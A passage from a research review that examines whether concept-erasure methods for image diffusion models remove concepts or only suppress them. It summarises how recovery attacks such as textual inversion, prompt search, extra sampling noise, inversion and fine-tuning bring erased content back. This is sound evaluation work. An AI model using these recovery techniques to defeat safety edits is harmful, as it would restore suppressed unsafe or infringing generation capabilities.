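E is a list of concepts to erase, P is a list of concepts to preserve, c is a concept's text vector and W₀ is the old matrix. The target v\* is what the old matrix produced for a harmless substitute, such as "art" in place of an artist's name. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

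W = (Σ over E v\*cᵀ + Σ over P W₀ccᵀ)(Σ over E ccᵀ + Σ over P ccᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose text vectors had only two entries and the old matrix was the single row (3, 1). It maps "Van Gogh", (1, 0), to 3 and "art", (0, 1), to 1. It maps another painter, whom the developer wants to keep, from (0.6, 0.8) to 2.6. The solution is W = (1, 2.5), which maps "Van Gogh" to 1, the old value for "art", and keeps the other painter at 2.6. But it also moves "art" from 1 to 2.5, because the developer didn't list it as a concept to preserve.

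The edit takes less than a minute. It changes only the key and value matrices, leaving the text encoder and the rest of the denoiser untouched, including all the layers that work on the picture without reading the prompt. The denoiser receives something like "art" where the user wrote "Van Gogh". UCE therefore seems unlikely to remove the ability to paint in his style, except for whatever part of that ability is stored in the matrices it edits.

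Erasing many concepts at once also degrades images on ordinary prompts. Gandikota and colleagues took a set of 1,000 artists, erased some from the model and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, a standard measure of image quality on ordinary prompts (lower is better) was 15.09, close to the base model's 14.49. With 500 erased, it was 72.40, and the images no longer matched their prompts well.

### Making the pictures themselves unlikely

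Gradient ascent trains an image generator's denoiser to make larger errors on pictures of the target concept. Lu and colleagues first had the base model generate 500 such pictures, then ran the training for 60 steps, or only 10 for two of the concepts, garbage trucks and English springer spaniels. They kept the training short because longer gradient ascent is known to ruin a model's other abilities.

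Task vectors reach a similar result by a detour. Developers first fine-tune the model to be better at the concept, note how each weight changed, and then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = w₀ − α(w₁ − w₀)

Here w₀ is the original weights and w₁ is the fine-tuned weights. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps and used α = 1.75, so a weight that had risen from 2.0 to 2.1 would become 1.825.

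Neither method confines its changes to the layers that process the prompt or includes a term that protects other concepts, so both are more likely than UCE to remove a concept rather than suppress it. However, the 500 pictures came with their prompts, so even gradient ascent could succeed partly by disrupting how the model responds to the concept's name.

### Searching for inputs that still work

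Editing a model to erase a concept by name often leaves other inputs that bring the concept back. RECE and STEREO try to address this. RECE makes a closed-form edit like UCE's, then searches for a text vector that makes the edited model draw the concept again. It removes that vector's effect with another closed-form edit, and can repeat the process. STEREO first uses the same kind of search to find artificial words that still produce the concept, then fine-tunes the model to suppress all the directions these words span.

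During the edit, both methods search for text vectors that recover the erased concept. If the same kind of search later fails on the erased model, that is weaker evidence of removal than it would be for a model edited without such a search.

### Leaving the weights alone

Inference-time methods intervene while the model generates a picture. SAeUron runs a sparse autoencoder on the denoiser's activations, finds the features active mainly for the target concept, and switches them off at each denoising step. SEOT alters the text vectors, and SLD steers denoising away from unwanted content.

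These methods leave all of the base model's weights in place, and anyone who runs the software can delete the extra step, so no experiment is needed to show that they don't remove the ability. SAeUron gates the ability by construction, but it is still a useful comparison. If an edit to the weights behaves just like SAeUron in every test, there is little reason to believe that the edit removed the ability.

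### Avoidance and destruction

In the published version of their study, Lu and colleagues distinguish more precisely between guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Destruction lowers the model's unconditional likelihood of producing the concept, which is the probability that it generates such pictures without a prompt.

Avoidance and destruction should produce different replacement images. If the prompt no longer steers towards golf balls, the pictures should resemble unprompted ones and vary a lot. If the prompt still steers towards golf balls but the model can't draw them, it should consistently draw the nearest thing it can. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, in *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, call these consistent replacements "memory sinks". They also found a text vector that made the base model draw the same replacements about as consistently as the edited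 model did, so the edit had redirected the prompt to something the model could already draw.

To test the predictions, Lu and colleagues edited models at increasing strengths, prompted each with the erased name and generated 25 pictures per concept. They converted the pictures to CLIP vectors and measured how far the average had moved from the base model's. Gradient ascent and task vectors moved the average steadily further away as the edit grew stronger, and the pictures tended to settle on one alternative. ESD-x and ESD-u moved it more abruptly, then changed it little under stronger edits, and produced more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues conclude from this and from their recovery tests that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

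The tracking results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit others. ESD's objective is built around the unprompted estimate, so it should produce varied pictures whether or not the ability survives. If a developer used UCE to replace "Van Gogh" with "Monet", the replacements would be very consistent even though the ability to imitate Van Gogh would be mostly intact. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent alternatives. The shapes of the curves are also hard to compare, because edit strength has no common unit. A task vector moves every weight in a straight line as α increases, and this alone might make the pictures change steadily.

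Some methods don't fit either account well. After gradient ascent, a classifier found the target in only 0.6% of the pictures, but those pictures still had a higher CLIP similarity to the erased name (24.3) than ESD-u's did (20.9). This would be expected if gradient ascent makes the model draw a near neighbour of the target. STEREO resists many recovery tests about as well as gradient ascent, yet its pictures had the lowest similarity score, 19.6. These differences are modest, since the scores for a single method typically varied by 2 to 5 points between concepts.

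Retain-only models are a better check. Cho and colleagues' retain-only models produced images in a consistent wrong style, much as the destruction account predicts. This supports the inference that a model missing an ability will produce consistent replacements, but diagnosing removal requires inferring a missing ability from consistent replacements, which the result doesn't support.

### The cost to unrelated concepts

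The methods that look most like removal also do the most harm to the model's pictures of other concepts. For each of 13 concepts, Lu and colleagues used a model with that concept erased to generate 10 pictures of each of the other 12, then counted how many a classifier recognised.

| Method | Erased concept found when named | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
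| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

For comparison, the classifier recognised 78.0% of the base model's pictures of the concepts. The rate for UCE is close to that, while the rates for gradient ascent and STEREO are about a third lower.

General damage to the model complicates any recovery test. A model that struggles to draw a church may fail to produce a golf ball because it now draws badly, and that failure would look like successful removal. A useful control would be a model from which the same method had erased something else, such as parachutes. If the golf ball test also failed on that model, general damage would be the likely explanation. If it failed only on the model with golf balls erased, the case for removal would be much stronger.

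### When concepts overlap

Some of this damage may be unavoidable. Wang and colleagues argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that any edit strong enough to stop a concept from appearing must disturb the concepts that share its activations.

They record the average output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser, halfway through the 50 denoising steps. The activations from all prompts that produce a horse make up the horse region, and other concepts have regions of their own. After thickening each region by a small radius, they define the overlap coefficient:

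κ = (volume of the horse region shared with other concepts) / (volume of the horse region)

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions. Wang and colleagues therefore took 50 prompts per concept and measured the share of horse activations that were as close to a related concept's activations as horse activations typically are to each other. The estimate was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The ranking was fairly stable, but the values varied. For example, castle's estimate was 0.27 at step 25 and 0.77 at step 10.

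Two further quantities describe the edit. An edit is ε-robust if no prompt whatsoever produces the target with a probability above ε. The preservation error γ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts, on average, from where they were in the base model. The theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations change.

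In the proof, a horse prompt produces a horse with probability 1 before the edit and at most ε after it. If moving the activation by one unit changes this probability by at most L, the edit must move the activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap and move by as much, so the average movement is at least κ times that distance. With ε = 0.05 and the estimate L = 0.174, a horse activation must move by about 5.5. The bound on γ is then about 4.4 for horse and 1.5 for castle.

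One of the theorem's two stated assumptions is that L exists, both for different prompts in one model and for the same prompt before and after an edit. Wang and colleagues checked pairs of prompts in the base model and found that none required an L above 0.174. Some finite L will fit any finite set of pairs, so the result is informative because L was small. They didn't check the same prompt before and after an edit, which is the case the proof uses.

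The other assumption is that every robust edit moves all the target's activations by at least some minimum distance. The evidence for this comes from tests of six methods, with horse as the only target. All six moved the horse activations, by roughly 6 to 16 on average. They also moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer more than those for castles and cars. These results agree with the theorem, although several of the methods were far from robust.

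The proof also depends on prompts for other concepts falling in the overlap at least as often as its volume suggests. Its weakest step is extending the minimum distance, which applies to prompts that produce horses, to a donkey prompt in the overlap. This step assumes that an edit moves nearby activations in similar ways. But if one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, the theorem's smoothness assumption puts their activations at least 1/L apart, or about 5.7. That is slightly more than the distance the horse activation has to move, so an edit could in principle move the horse activation and leave the donkey activation where it was.

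### Thirteen methods compared

The trade-off appears in practice, independently of the proof. Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase the five targets above from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the results with prompts that named the target, indirect prompts that mentioned only things associated with it (a jockey and a racetrack for a horse), and prompts for related and unrelated concepts. The table gives averages for seven of the methods, and the last two columns are relative to the base model.

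| Method | Target absent when named | Target appears from indirect prompts | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| SAeUron (four targets) | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
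| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method made the target disappear more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of related concepts. The gentler methods still let indirect prompts produce the target. With "horse" erased, these prompts produced a horse 33.5% of the time after ESD, 38.5% after SEOT and 39.5% after SAeUron, compared with 7.5% after STEREO and 75.5% in the base model. SLD leaked less than STEREO without changing any weights, so a low leakage rate doesn't show that the concept was removed from the model.

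STEREO's harm to related concepts also grew with the overlap. It kept 31.96% of related concepts when erasing castle, 27.60% for cat, 14.71% for horse, 13.75% for bear and 1.81% for dog. A few methods combined strong erasure with good preservation on individual targets, but only where the overlap was low. SEOT, for instance, removed castles from 98% of pictures and kept 98% of related buildings.

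The choice of related concepts explains part of this pattern. The related concepts for dog were all dogs themselves (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever). STEREO scored 1.81% on this list, so a model with dogs erased could hardly draw a beagle, and most developers who wanted to erase dogs would count that as a success. ESD scored 93.51% on the same list, so its model still drew labradors and puppies, which looks more like incomplete erasure than careful preservation. The list for castle was mostly other kinds of building, such as palaces and cathedrals, so the comparison between castle and dog is uneven.

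Horse is a more informative case because its list includes both horses and other animals. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse activations, as expected for female horses, while donkeys cover 41% and zebras 30%. Distinct animals therefore share activations, but less than one would expect from the headline figure of 0.81.

There is less evidence from other generators. On SDXL, ESD kept fewer related concepts when the estimated overlap was higher, with 90.9% kept for cat (overlap 0.65), 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). On FLUX, ESD kept only 36 to 41% of related concepts and at least 95% of unrelated ones, but Wang and colleagues could not get a usable estimate of the overlap.

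### Whether the bound applies to removal

The theorem does not show that a model without the concept of a horse can't draw donkeys well, which would be its most important implication. γ measures distance from the base model's activations, which is a poor guide to damage. When castle was the target, ESD moved the activations for related buildings by 128.4 on average and kept 83% of those buildings, while STEREO moved them by only 75.9 and kept 32%.

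Two networks can draw identical pictures with different activations. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes the activations but not the pictures. A model trained from scratch without horses would have its own internal arrangement, so its γ would probably be large even if it drew donkeys perfectly. It would satisfy the inequality easily, but we could not infer the quality of its pictures from that.

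Meeting the robustness condition also takes more than removing the concept, since even a model that never learned about horses might draw one when prompted for a sleek donkey with short ears.

Wang and colleagues present the theorem as valid for any unlearning mechanism. That may be right for the inequality, if one grants the assumptions, but the inequality limits only how close a model can stay to the base model while it suppresses a concept under every prompt. This limit matters for editing, where developers start from the base model and want to change as little as possible. It doesn't establish whether donkeys must get worse when horses are truly gone. To test that, someone would have to train a generator without horses, mares or ponies and compare its donkeys with the base model's.

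## Recovering erased concepts without changing the model's weights

If an edited generator draws golf balls again when given a different input, the edit may never have removed the ability. Researchers have built many recovery tests on this idea, often as attacks on particular erasure methods, and *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) sums up the results by saying that erased concepts are "often suppressed, not removed". That may well be right, but some of these tests give the model so much help that their success is only weak evidence that the ability survived the edit.

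Lu and colleagues applied five such tests, which they call probes, to the same set of erased models. They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects included churches, golf balls, French horns and tench (a freshwater fish), and the styles were those of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier's top guess was the erased object. The percentages cover only the objects, because Lu and colleagues scored the styles by CLIP similarity.

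| Method | Name only | Learned vector | Searched prompt | Unfinished picture (10 of 50 steps) | Extra noise | Masked picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 69.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 69.1 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 68.2 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 68.5 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 63.8 |
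| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 66.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 61.7 |

The base model scores 78.0% when the prompt names the object, so that is roughly the ceiling.

The ranking of the erasure methods depends on the probe. Gradient ascent looks the most thorough against learned vectors and unfinished pictures, while STEREO looks the most thorough against searched prompts and extra noise. RECE ranks third against searched prompts and fifth against learned vectors. UCE and ESD-x do badly against every probe.

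### Learned vectors and searched prompts

The learned-vector probe uses a technique called textual inversion. Researchers add a made-up word to the prompt and adjust its text vector v, leaving every weight of the erased model fixed, to minimise the average of

‖n − e(x, v)‖²

over noisy pictures of the target concept. This is the same error as in ordinary training, except that only v changes. They then prompt the erased model with the made-up word.

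With UCE, this raised the share of pictures showing the erased object from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the base model's rate. This is unsurprising given how UCE works. In the earlier example with two-entry text vectors, the old matrix (3, 1) turned "Van Gogh" into 3, while the edited matrix (1, 2.5) turns it into 1. But the edited matrix still turns (0.5, 1) into 3, so a search that can pick any vector can recover the old value. In a real model, the search is harder because one vector has to suit many matrices at once, but it can also adjust hundreds of entries.

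A high score shows that the erased model can produce the object with its current weights. Some of the necessary information may have come from the vector, though, because Lu and colleagues fitted each one to 100 pictures of the concept.

The searched-prompt probe, an existing method called UnlearnDiffAtk, looks for a string of tokens instead of a freely adjustable vector. It recovered less than the learned vector did from five of the seven erasure methods, but more from gradient ascent (6.5% against 0.6%) and task vectors (10.3% against 6.2%). Neither search is exhaustive, so a low score shows only that one kind of search failed. With RECE, whose edit is designed to cancel text vectors that bring the concept back, searched prompts reached only 7.2%, while learned vectors reached 58.2%.

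### Unfinished and masked pictures

Two of the probes give the erased model part of a picture. In one, the handover described earlier for Van Gogh's style, the erased model finishes a picture that the base model began. After a handover at step 5 of 50, the UCE model finished 42.7% of the pictures as the erased object, compared with 3.2% for STEREO and 1.1% for gradient ascent. After a handover at step 10, the figures rose to 62.1%, 21.2% and 3.2%.

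The increase from 5 steps to 10 would happen whether or not the ability survived, since a later handover passes on more of the picture. An easy check would be to decode the unfinished picture at handover and run the classifier on it.

Comparing the erased models with each other is more informative, because they all continued pictures begun by the same base model. STEREO and gradient ascent harm unrelated concepts to about the same extent, so general damage probably doesn't explain why STEREO scored 21.2% and gradient ascent 3.2%. STEREO's training concentrates on text vectors, but an unfinished picture introduces the concept by another route. Most likely, STEREO blocks the text route and leaves some of the ability to draw the object in place. But Lu and colleagues had no retain-only model for comparison, and such a model might score anywhere between 3.2% and 21.2%, or even higher.

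The inpainting probe gives the model a picture with a hole to fill. Lu and colleagues covered the middle of each 512 by 512 pixel picture with a white square of 225 by 225 pixels, about 19% of the area. After the model filled the hole, they ran the classifier on the whole picture, including the 81% that the model had been given. A church with a hole in the middle is usually still recognisable as a church, which probably explains why the erased models all scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, against 77.7% for the base model. To interpret these scores, one would need the classifier's score on the same pictures with the hole painted grey.

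Lu and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity inside the hole alone, which avoids this problem. The base model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u looks more thorough than gradient ascent on this measure, the reverse of their order in every column of the table. However, the 0.9-point difference is small compared with the typical variation of about 3 points.

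The task-vector model filled the hole in *The Starry Night* with something recognisably similar to the original. Lu and colleagues take this kind of success as a sign that knowledge remains, because a model without the concept should not be able to fill the hole correctly. That seems too strong, since a model could continue the swirls surrounding the hole without having learned anything about Van Gogh.

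### Whether a probe supplies the concept

The main objection to recovery tests, already raised about soft-token attacks on language models, is that a probe may add the concept it seems to recover. Textual inversion is especially open to this objection because it was developed to add new concepts to a generator. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, describes it as one of the techniques that let users "inject concepts from a few reference images". A model that had never seen a golf ball but could draw white spheres and dimpled surfaces might need only a vector that combined them to draw one.

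Later work often assumes that any recovered concept comes from the erased model. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for example, describes the tests with masked and unfinished pictures as attempts to extract residual knowledge. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, noting that recovery probes differ in the information they supply about the concept. They also acknowledge that in their own test, which adds activations derived from the base model, the erased model might be building the target from those activations.

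The objection is more serious when a probe supplies more information. A learned vector contains hundreds of numbers, all fitted to pictures of the target. An unfinished picture contains 16,384 numbers, which come from a model that can draw the concept. Researchers have tried to answer the objection with probes that use no picture, a check on how plausible the recovered input is, and controls in which the model never learned the concept.

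### Extra noise during sampling

Lu and colleagues' noise probe gives the erased model only a prompt that names the concept. After each denoising step, the sampling program puts some random noise back:

new x = (x − αe) + ηn

Here αe is the noise that the step removes, n is fresh random noise, and η controls how much of n the program adds. The reasoning is that an edit may steer the developing picture away from the concept along one path, and random nudges may move it onto another where the model can still produce the concept.

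ESD-x reached 30.7%, ESD-u 27.7% and UCE 21.9%. In one case the probe recovered a church from models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO, where both input searches had failed with the same prompt and starting noise. Such cases must be rare, since the overall rates for those two editing methods were 2.7% and 1.1%.

Some of the recovery this probe appears to show could be due to selection, however. Lu and colleagues made 24 versions of each picture with different amounts of noise and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. If a model showed the concept in 1% of its pictures, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 24 showed it would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%. Versions made from the same prompt are not really independent, so the actual chance is probably lower.

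Lu and colleagues also tried two standard samplers that add ordinary amounts of noise. For UCE, these gave rates of 18.3% and 16.9%, so the extra noise added little beyond the effect of ordinary random sampling. For ESD-u, they gave 13.8% and 13.0%, and the extra noise doubled the rate. The comparison is fair only if every sampler had the same number of tries. If so, the choice of sampler matters a good deal even for ordinary erasure scores, because Lu and colleagues say that a sampler without randomness produces the target close to 0% of the time.

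They support the probe with a mathematical argument that extra noise gives the erased model a nonzero probability of producing the concept. But they assume that traces of the concept survive in the model, which is the point in dispute. The conclusion is also very weak, because random noise could in principle produce any picture by chance.

Even so, this probe answers the objection best of the five. Choosing one picture out of 24 supplies at most log₂ 24 bits of information about the target, or about 4.6, which isn't enough to describe a French horn. A generator that had never learned to draw one might sometimes produce a similar instrument, but it is hard to see why it would match the rates of ESD-x and ESD-u. The probe also distinguishes between newer methods. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) applies a noise-based test to models edited to erase ten celebrities, and reports a recovery score of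 39.63% for an earlier method and 14.94% for a version of that method trained on more varied prompts.

### How likely the starting noise is

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, go to the other extreme and use a complete picture of the erased concept. With a sampler that adds no randomness, each starting noise leads to one picture for a given prompt. Inversion runs this process backwards, from a picture's latent to a starting noise that should reproduce the picture. The researchers then run the erased model forwards from that noise, with the picture's caption as the prompt, and compare the result with the original.

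Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced pictures of the concepts about as well as the base model did. After ESD, a classifier recognised 96% of the reproduced churches and 88% of the Van Goghs, the same percentages as for the base model. This alone is weak evidence that the concepts survived erasure, because the starting noise for each picture has 16,384 entries, as many as the latent it came from, and could contain the picture in another form.

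Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also measured how likely each starting noise was. A sampler normally draws every entry of the noise from a standard normal distribution, so the negative log-likelihood of a starting noise z is

NLL(z) = 8,192 ln(2π) + ½ Σ zᵢ²

For genuine random noise it averages about 23,200, with a standard deviation of 91. Lower values are not always better. If every entry were zero, the NLL would be about 15,000, the lowest possible, but the model would produce a poor picture because it never saw such an input in training. What matters is how far the values lie from those of genuine noise, in either direction. The measure they propose is the relative distance:

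d = EMD(E, N) / EMD(R, N)

E is the set of NLL values for pictures of the erased concept, R is the set for ordinary photographs without it, and N is the set for random noise. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match another. If d is about 1, the starting noise needed for a picture of the erased concept is no more unusual than the noise needed for an ordinary photograph. A successful edit should make d large, and in a hypothetical example of good erasure it is 43.

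No method came near that. The highest value was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes, compared with 2.17 for parachutes in the base model. These are the results for four other concepts:

| Concept | d, base model | d, after ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| Van Gogh | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42 |

(The EMD values behave like squared distances, so a d of 2 means that the churches are only about 1.4 times as far from random noise as the ordinary photographs are.)

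Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that erased models do not forget. The edits do seem to have had little effect on d. This could be because the ability survived or because d hardly depends on it. The base model's values somewhat favour the second explanation. They range from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes, although neither concept had been erased, so something else about the pictures must strongly affect d. A generator trained without churches would show which explanation is right, but the study doesn't include one.

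The starting noises are also "likely" only in a relative sense. Rusanovsky and colleagues plot the values for one erased model, where the noises recovered from ordinary photographs had an average NLL of 24,900. This is more than 17 standard deviations above the average for random noise, so a sampler would almost never draw such a noise by chance. The NLL also depends only on the sum of the squared entries, not on their arrangement, so a starting noise with an ordinary NLL could still contain a faint outline of a church.

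Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result using a model from which churches had been erased. The scrambled picture had an NLL of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact picture, and the model reproduced the scrambled one much less accurately. So the method separates natural pictures from very unnatural ones. But a photograph of a church counts as natural even for a model never trained on churches, since it consists of stone, sky and windows.

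They also found, for each picture they tried, at least ten widely separated starting noises that reproduce it, and suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. This may be true under their definition, which counts a picture as remembered if the model can produce it, whether by learning it in training or by generalising. Under the retain-only criterion, producing a picture by generalising doesn't show that erasure failed. If a good generator can reproduce almost any photograph from a suitable starting noise, a model never trained on pictures of churches would also fail their test.

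### Concepts the model never knew

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried inversion on an untrained denoiser with random weights. They inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift. Detectors found Van Gogh's style in 48% of the reproductions from the first set and recognised Swift in 86% of those from the second.

The formula for inversion suggests how this can happen. Each step shrinks the latent slightly and adds some of the network's estimated noise. If an untrained network's estimates are close to zero, the steps do little except shrink the latent, so the "starting noise" is a faint copy of the picture, which the sampler scales back up. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that the sum of squares along these paths was far below what real diffusion would give. After they penalised such paths, the untrained network's success rate fell to 0% for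 both sets of pictures, while the corrected test still recovered erased concepts from edited models.

This is a serious problem for any study that relies on reproduction alone. It is less serious for Rusanovsky and colleagues, since the NLL depends on the same sum of squares and would probably have exposed the untrained network. But an untrained network is also too easy a control, because it can't remove noise from any picture. The relevant comparison is with a competent generator that lacks one concept.

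Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, came closer to this in two tests of learned vectors. They first searched a large dataset of web images for four film characters, then applied textual inversion to each character in unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times in the dataset, Gwen Stacy a few times and Spiderman 2099 not at all. The learned vectors worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099. They then trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one with zeros and one without. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from the model trained without them.

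The digit experiment is a true but tiny retain-only comparison, and both results are evidence against the idea that a learned vector can supply every concept. But Pham and colleagues show example pictures without giving success rates, and "worse" could include partial success. The film characters may also differ in how hard they are to draw. Without a success rate for unknown concepts, we can't say how much of UCE's 71.2% a learned vector could have produced in a model that had never seen the objects.

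The case for suppression in ESD-x and ESD-u doesn't depend on that number, because extra noise brought back the objects in more than a quarter of cases without the model being given a picture or learned vector. The same is probably true of UCE, though its noise result is weaker. The evidence on STEREO comes mostly from the probe that gives the model unfinished pictures, which is more help than any other probe provides.

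Gradient ascent resisted nearly every recovery attempt, possibly because it removed the objects. But its score with a learned vector, 0.6%, may be lower than removal alone would produce. A competent generator that had never seen a golf ball might reach, say, 10% with a vector fitted to 100 pictures of golf balls. If so, gradient ascent would resemble edit C in the earlier invented example, which may have damaged the model or blocked the style without removing it.

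## Recovering erased concepts by further training

Any test that only varies an erased model's inputs can miss an ability that is intact but blocked by the edit. Fine-tuning can get around this limit because it can change the weights that do the blocking. But it can also add an ability the model never had. If an erased model generates images in Van Gogh's style after training on ten of his pictures, it may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one.

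How strongly a concept's return after further training indicates suppression depends on the training pictures. Some researchers train the erased model on pictures of the target concept. Others use related pictures, such as photographs of other celebrities when the target is one celebrity, or harmless pictures with no obvious link to the target. Recovery from unrelated pictures is the strongest evidence of suppression because they contain so little information about the concept. If a celebrity's face returned after training on photographs of shoes, nearly everything needed to draw it must already have been in the weights.

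### Training on the concept itself

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore each one in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a personalisation technique normally used to teach a generator about a particular subject, such as the user's own dog. It fine-tunes the model on a few pictures of the subject, captioned with a rare word. It also trains on pictures of the broader class, so that the model doesn't draw every dog as that dog.

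The other way was to run ESD in reverse. ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept's name, and the reversed version trains it to steer towards the name. For a church, the training target is

target = e₀(x, "building") + γ[e₀(x, "church") − e₀(x, no prompt)]

where γ sets the strength. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The base model's rate was 74.9%.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
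|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without removing them. That is probably true, but these results are weak evidence for it. The estimates in the reversed target appear to come from the base model, which can draw churches. They could hardly come from a model edited with ESD, because in that model the word "church" steers images away from churches, and adding more of its effect would steer them further away. If the estimates do come from the base model, the 76.7% shows only how fast the erased model can learn from a model that still has the ability.

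The DreamBooth results are also hard to interpret as recovery. After UCE and DreamBooth, the classifier recognised 98.5% of the chain saws, compared with 77.3% for the base model, so the example pictures must have contributed something. After UCE alone, golf balls were still recognisable in 68.5% of pictures, and DreamBooth training on golf balls reduced this to 15.0%. For Caravaggio's style, CLIP similarity after ESD and DreamBooth was 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the base model. Regaining the model's earlier ability could not explain this increase, though producing near-copies of the example paintings could.

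Liu and Zhang also timed the recovery of one object, the cassette player. DreamBooth took about 245 seconds on a single graphics card, and reversed ESD took about 369. The cassette player was a poor choice, because the classifier recognised only 6.8% of the ones the base model generated, which left very little to recover. They also had no comparison model that had never learned the objects, so these times can't show whether recovering an object is faster than learning it for the first time.

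### Training on related pictures

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe what they call concept resurgence, in which an erased concept returns after ordinary fine-tuning that doesn't include it. They tested ESD, UCE and two other erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and MACE combines a closed-form edit with LoRA training. After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen concepts of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities.

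The table shows how often the unwanted concept appeared in pictures from version 1.4, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Cars, ships and birds | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 35.5% | 0% → 10.0% | not tested |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
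| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The celebrity result for ESD is the most convincing. A generated picture counted only if the detector named the right person, and training on other people's faces gives a model almost no information about what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so its knowledge of her face must have survived the edit. The training pictures used for objects and unsafe content may have revealed more about the target. The Iron Man figures are too noisy to show much, and UCE had barely reduced unsafe content in the first place.

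Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for factors that make resurgence worse. With ESD, resurgence increased sharply as they erased more celebrities (1, 5, 10 or 100) or objects (1, 3 or 5) at once, but the number erased made no clear difference for the other methods. Most of ESD's protection against resurgence came from editing the cross-attention layers, and editing all the weights added a little more. UCE resisted resurgence best. LoRA training after UCE brought nothing back, and training all the weights brought back very little.

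The researchers also built a toy model to examine the cause. Its "pictures" are single numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on −2, and the concept is the interval from −2 to −1. For exact unlearning, they trained a small diffusion model on the data with every number in that interval left out. They then fine-tuned it on numbers from a second bell curve, centred on −1, again leaving out the interval.

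Even the exactly unlearned model gave the gap some probability, because diffusion models tend to learn smooth distributions, and fine-tuning increased that probability. Its training data contained no numbers from the interval, so this "resurgence" was not the recovery of something it had learned. The set-up makes the gap easy to fill, since it lies in the middle of the data and would contain about a third of each full bell curve. But a generator trained on donkeys and zebras could similarly come to produce horses without ever having been trained on them. Resurgence is therefore good evidence of suppression only for concepts that a model can't fill in from neighbouring ones, such as a particular person's face.

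### Training on unrelated, harmless pictures

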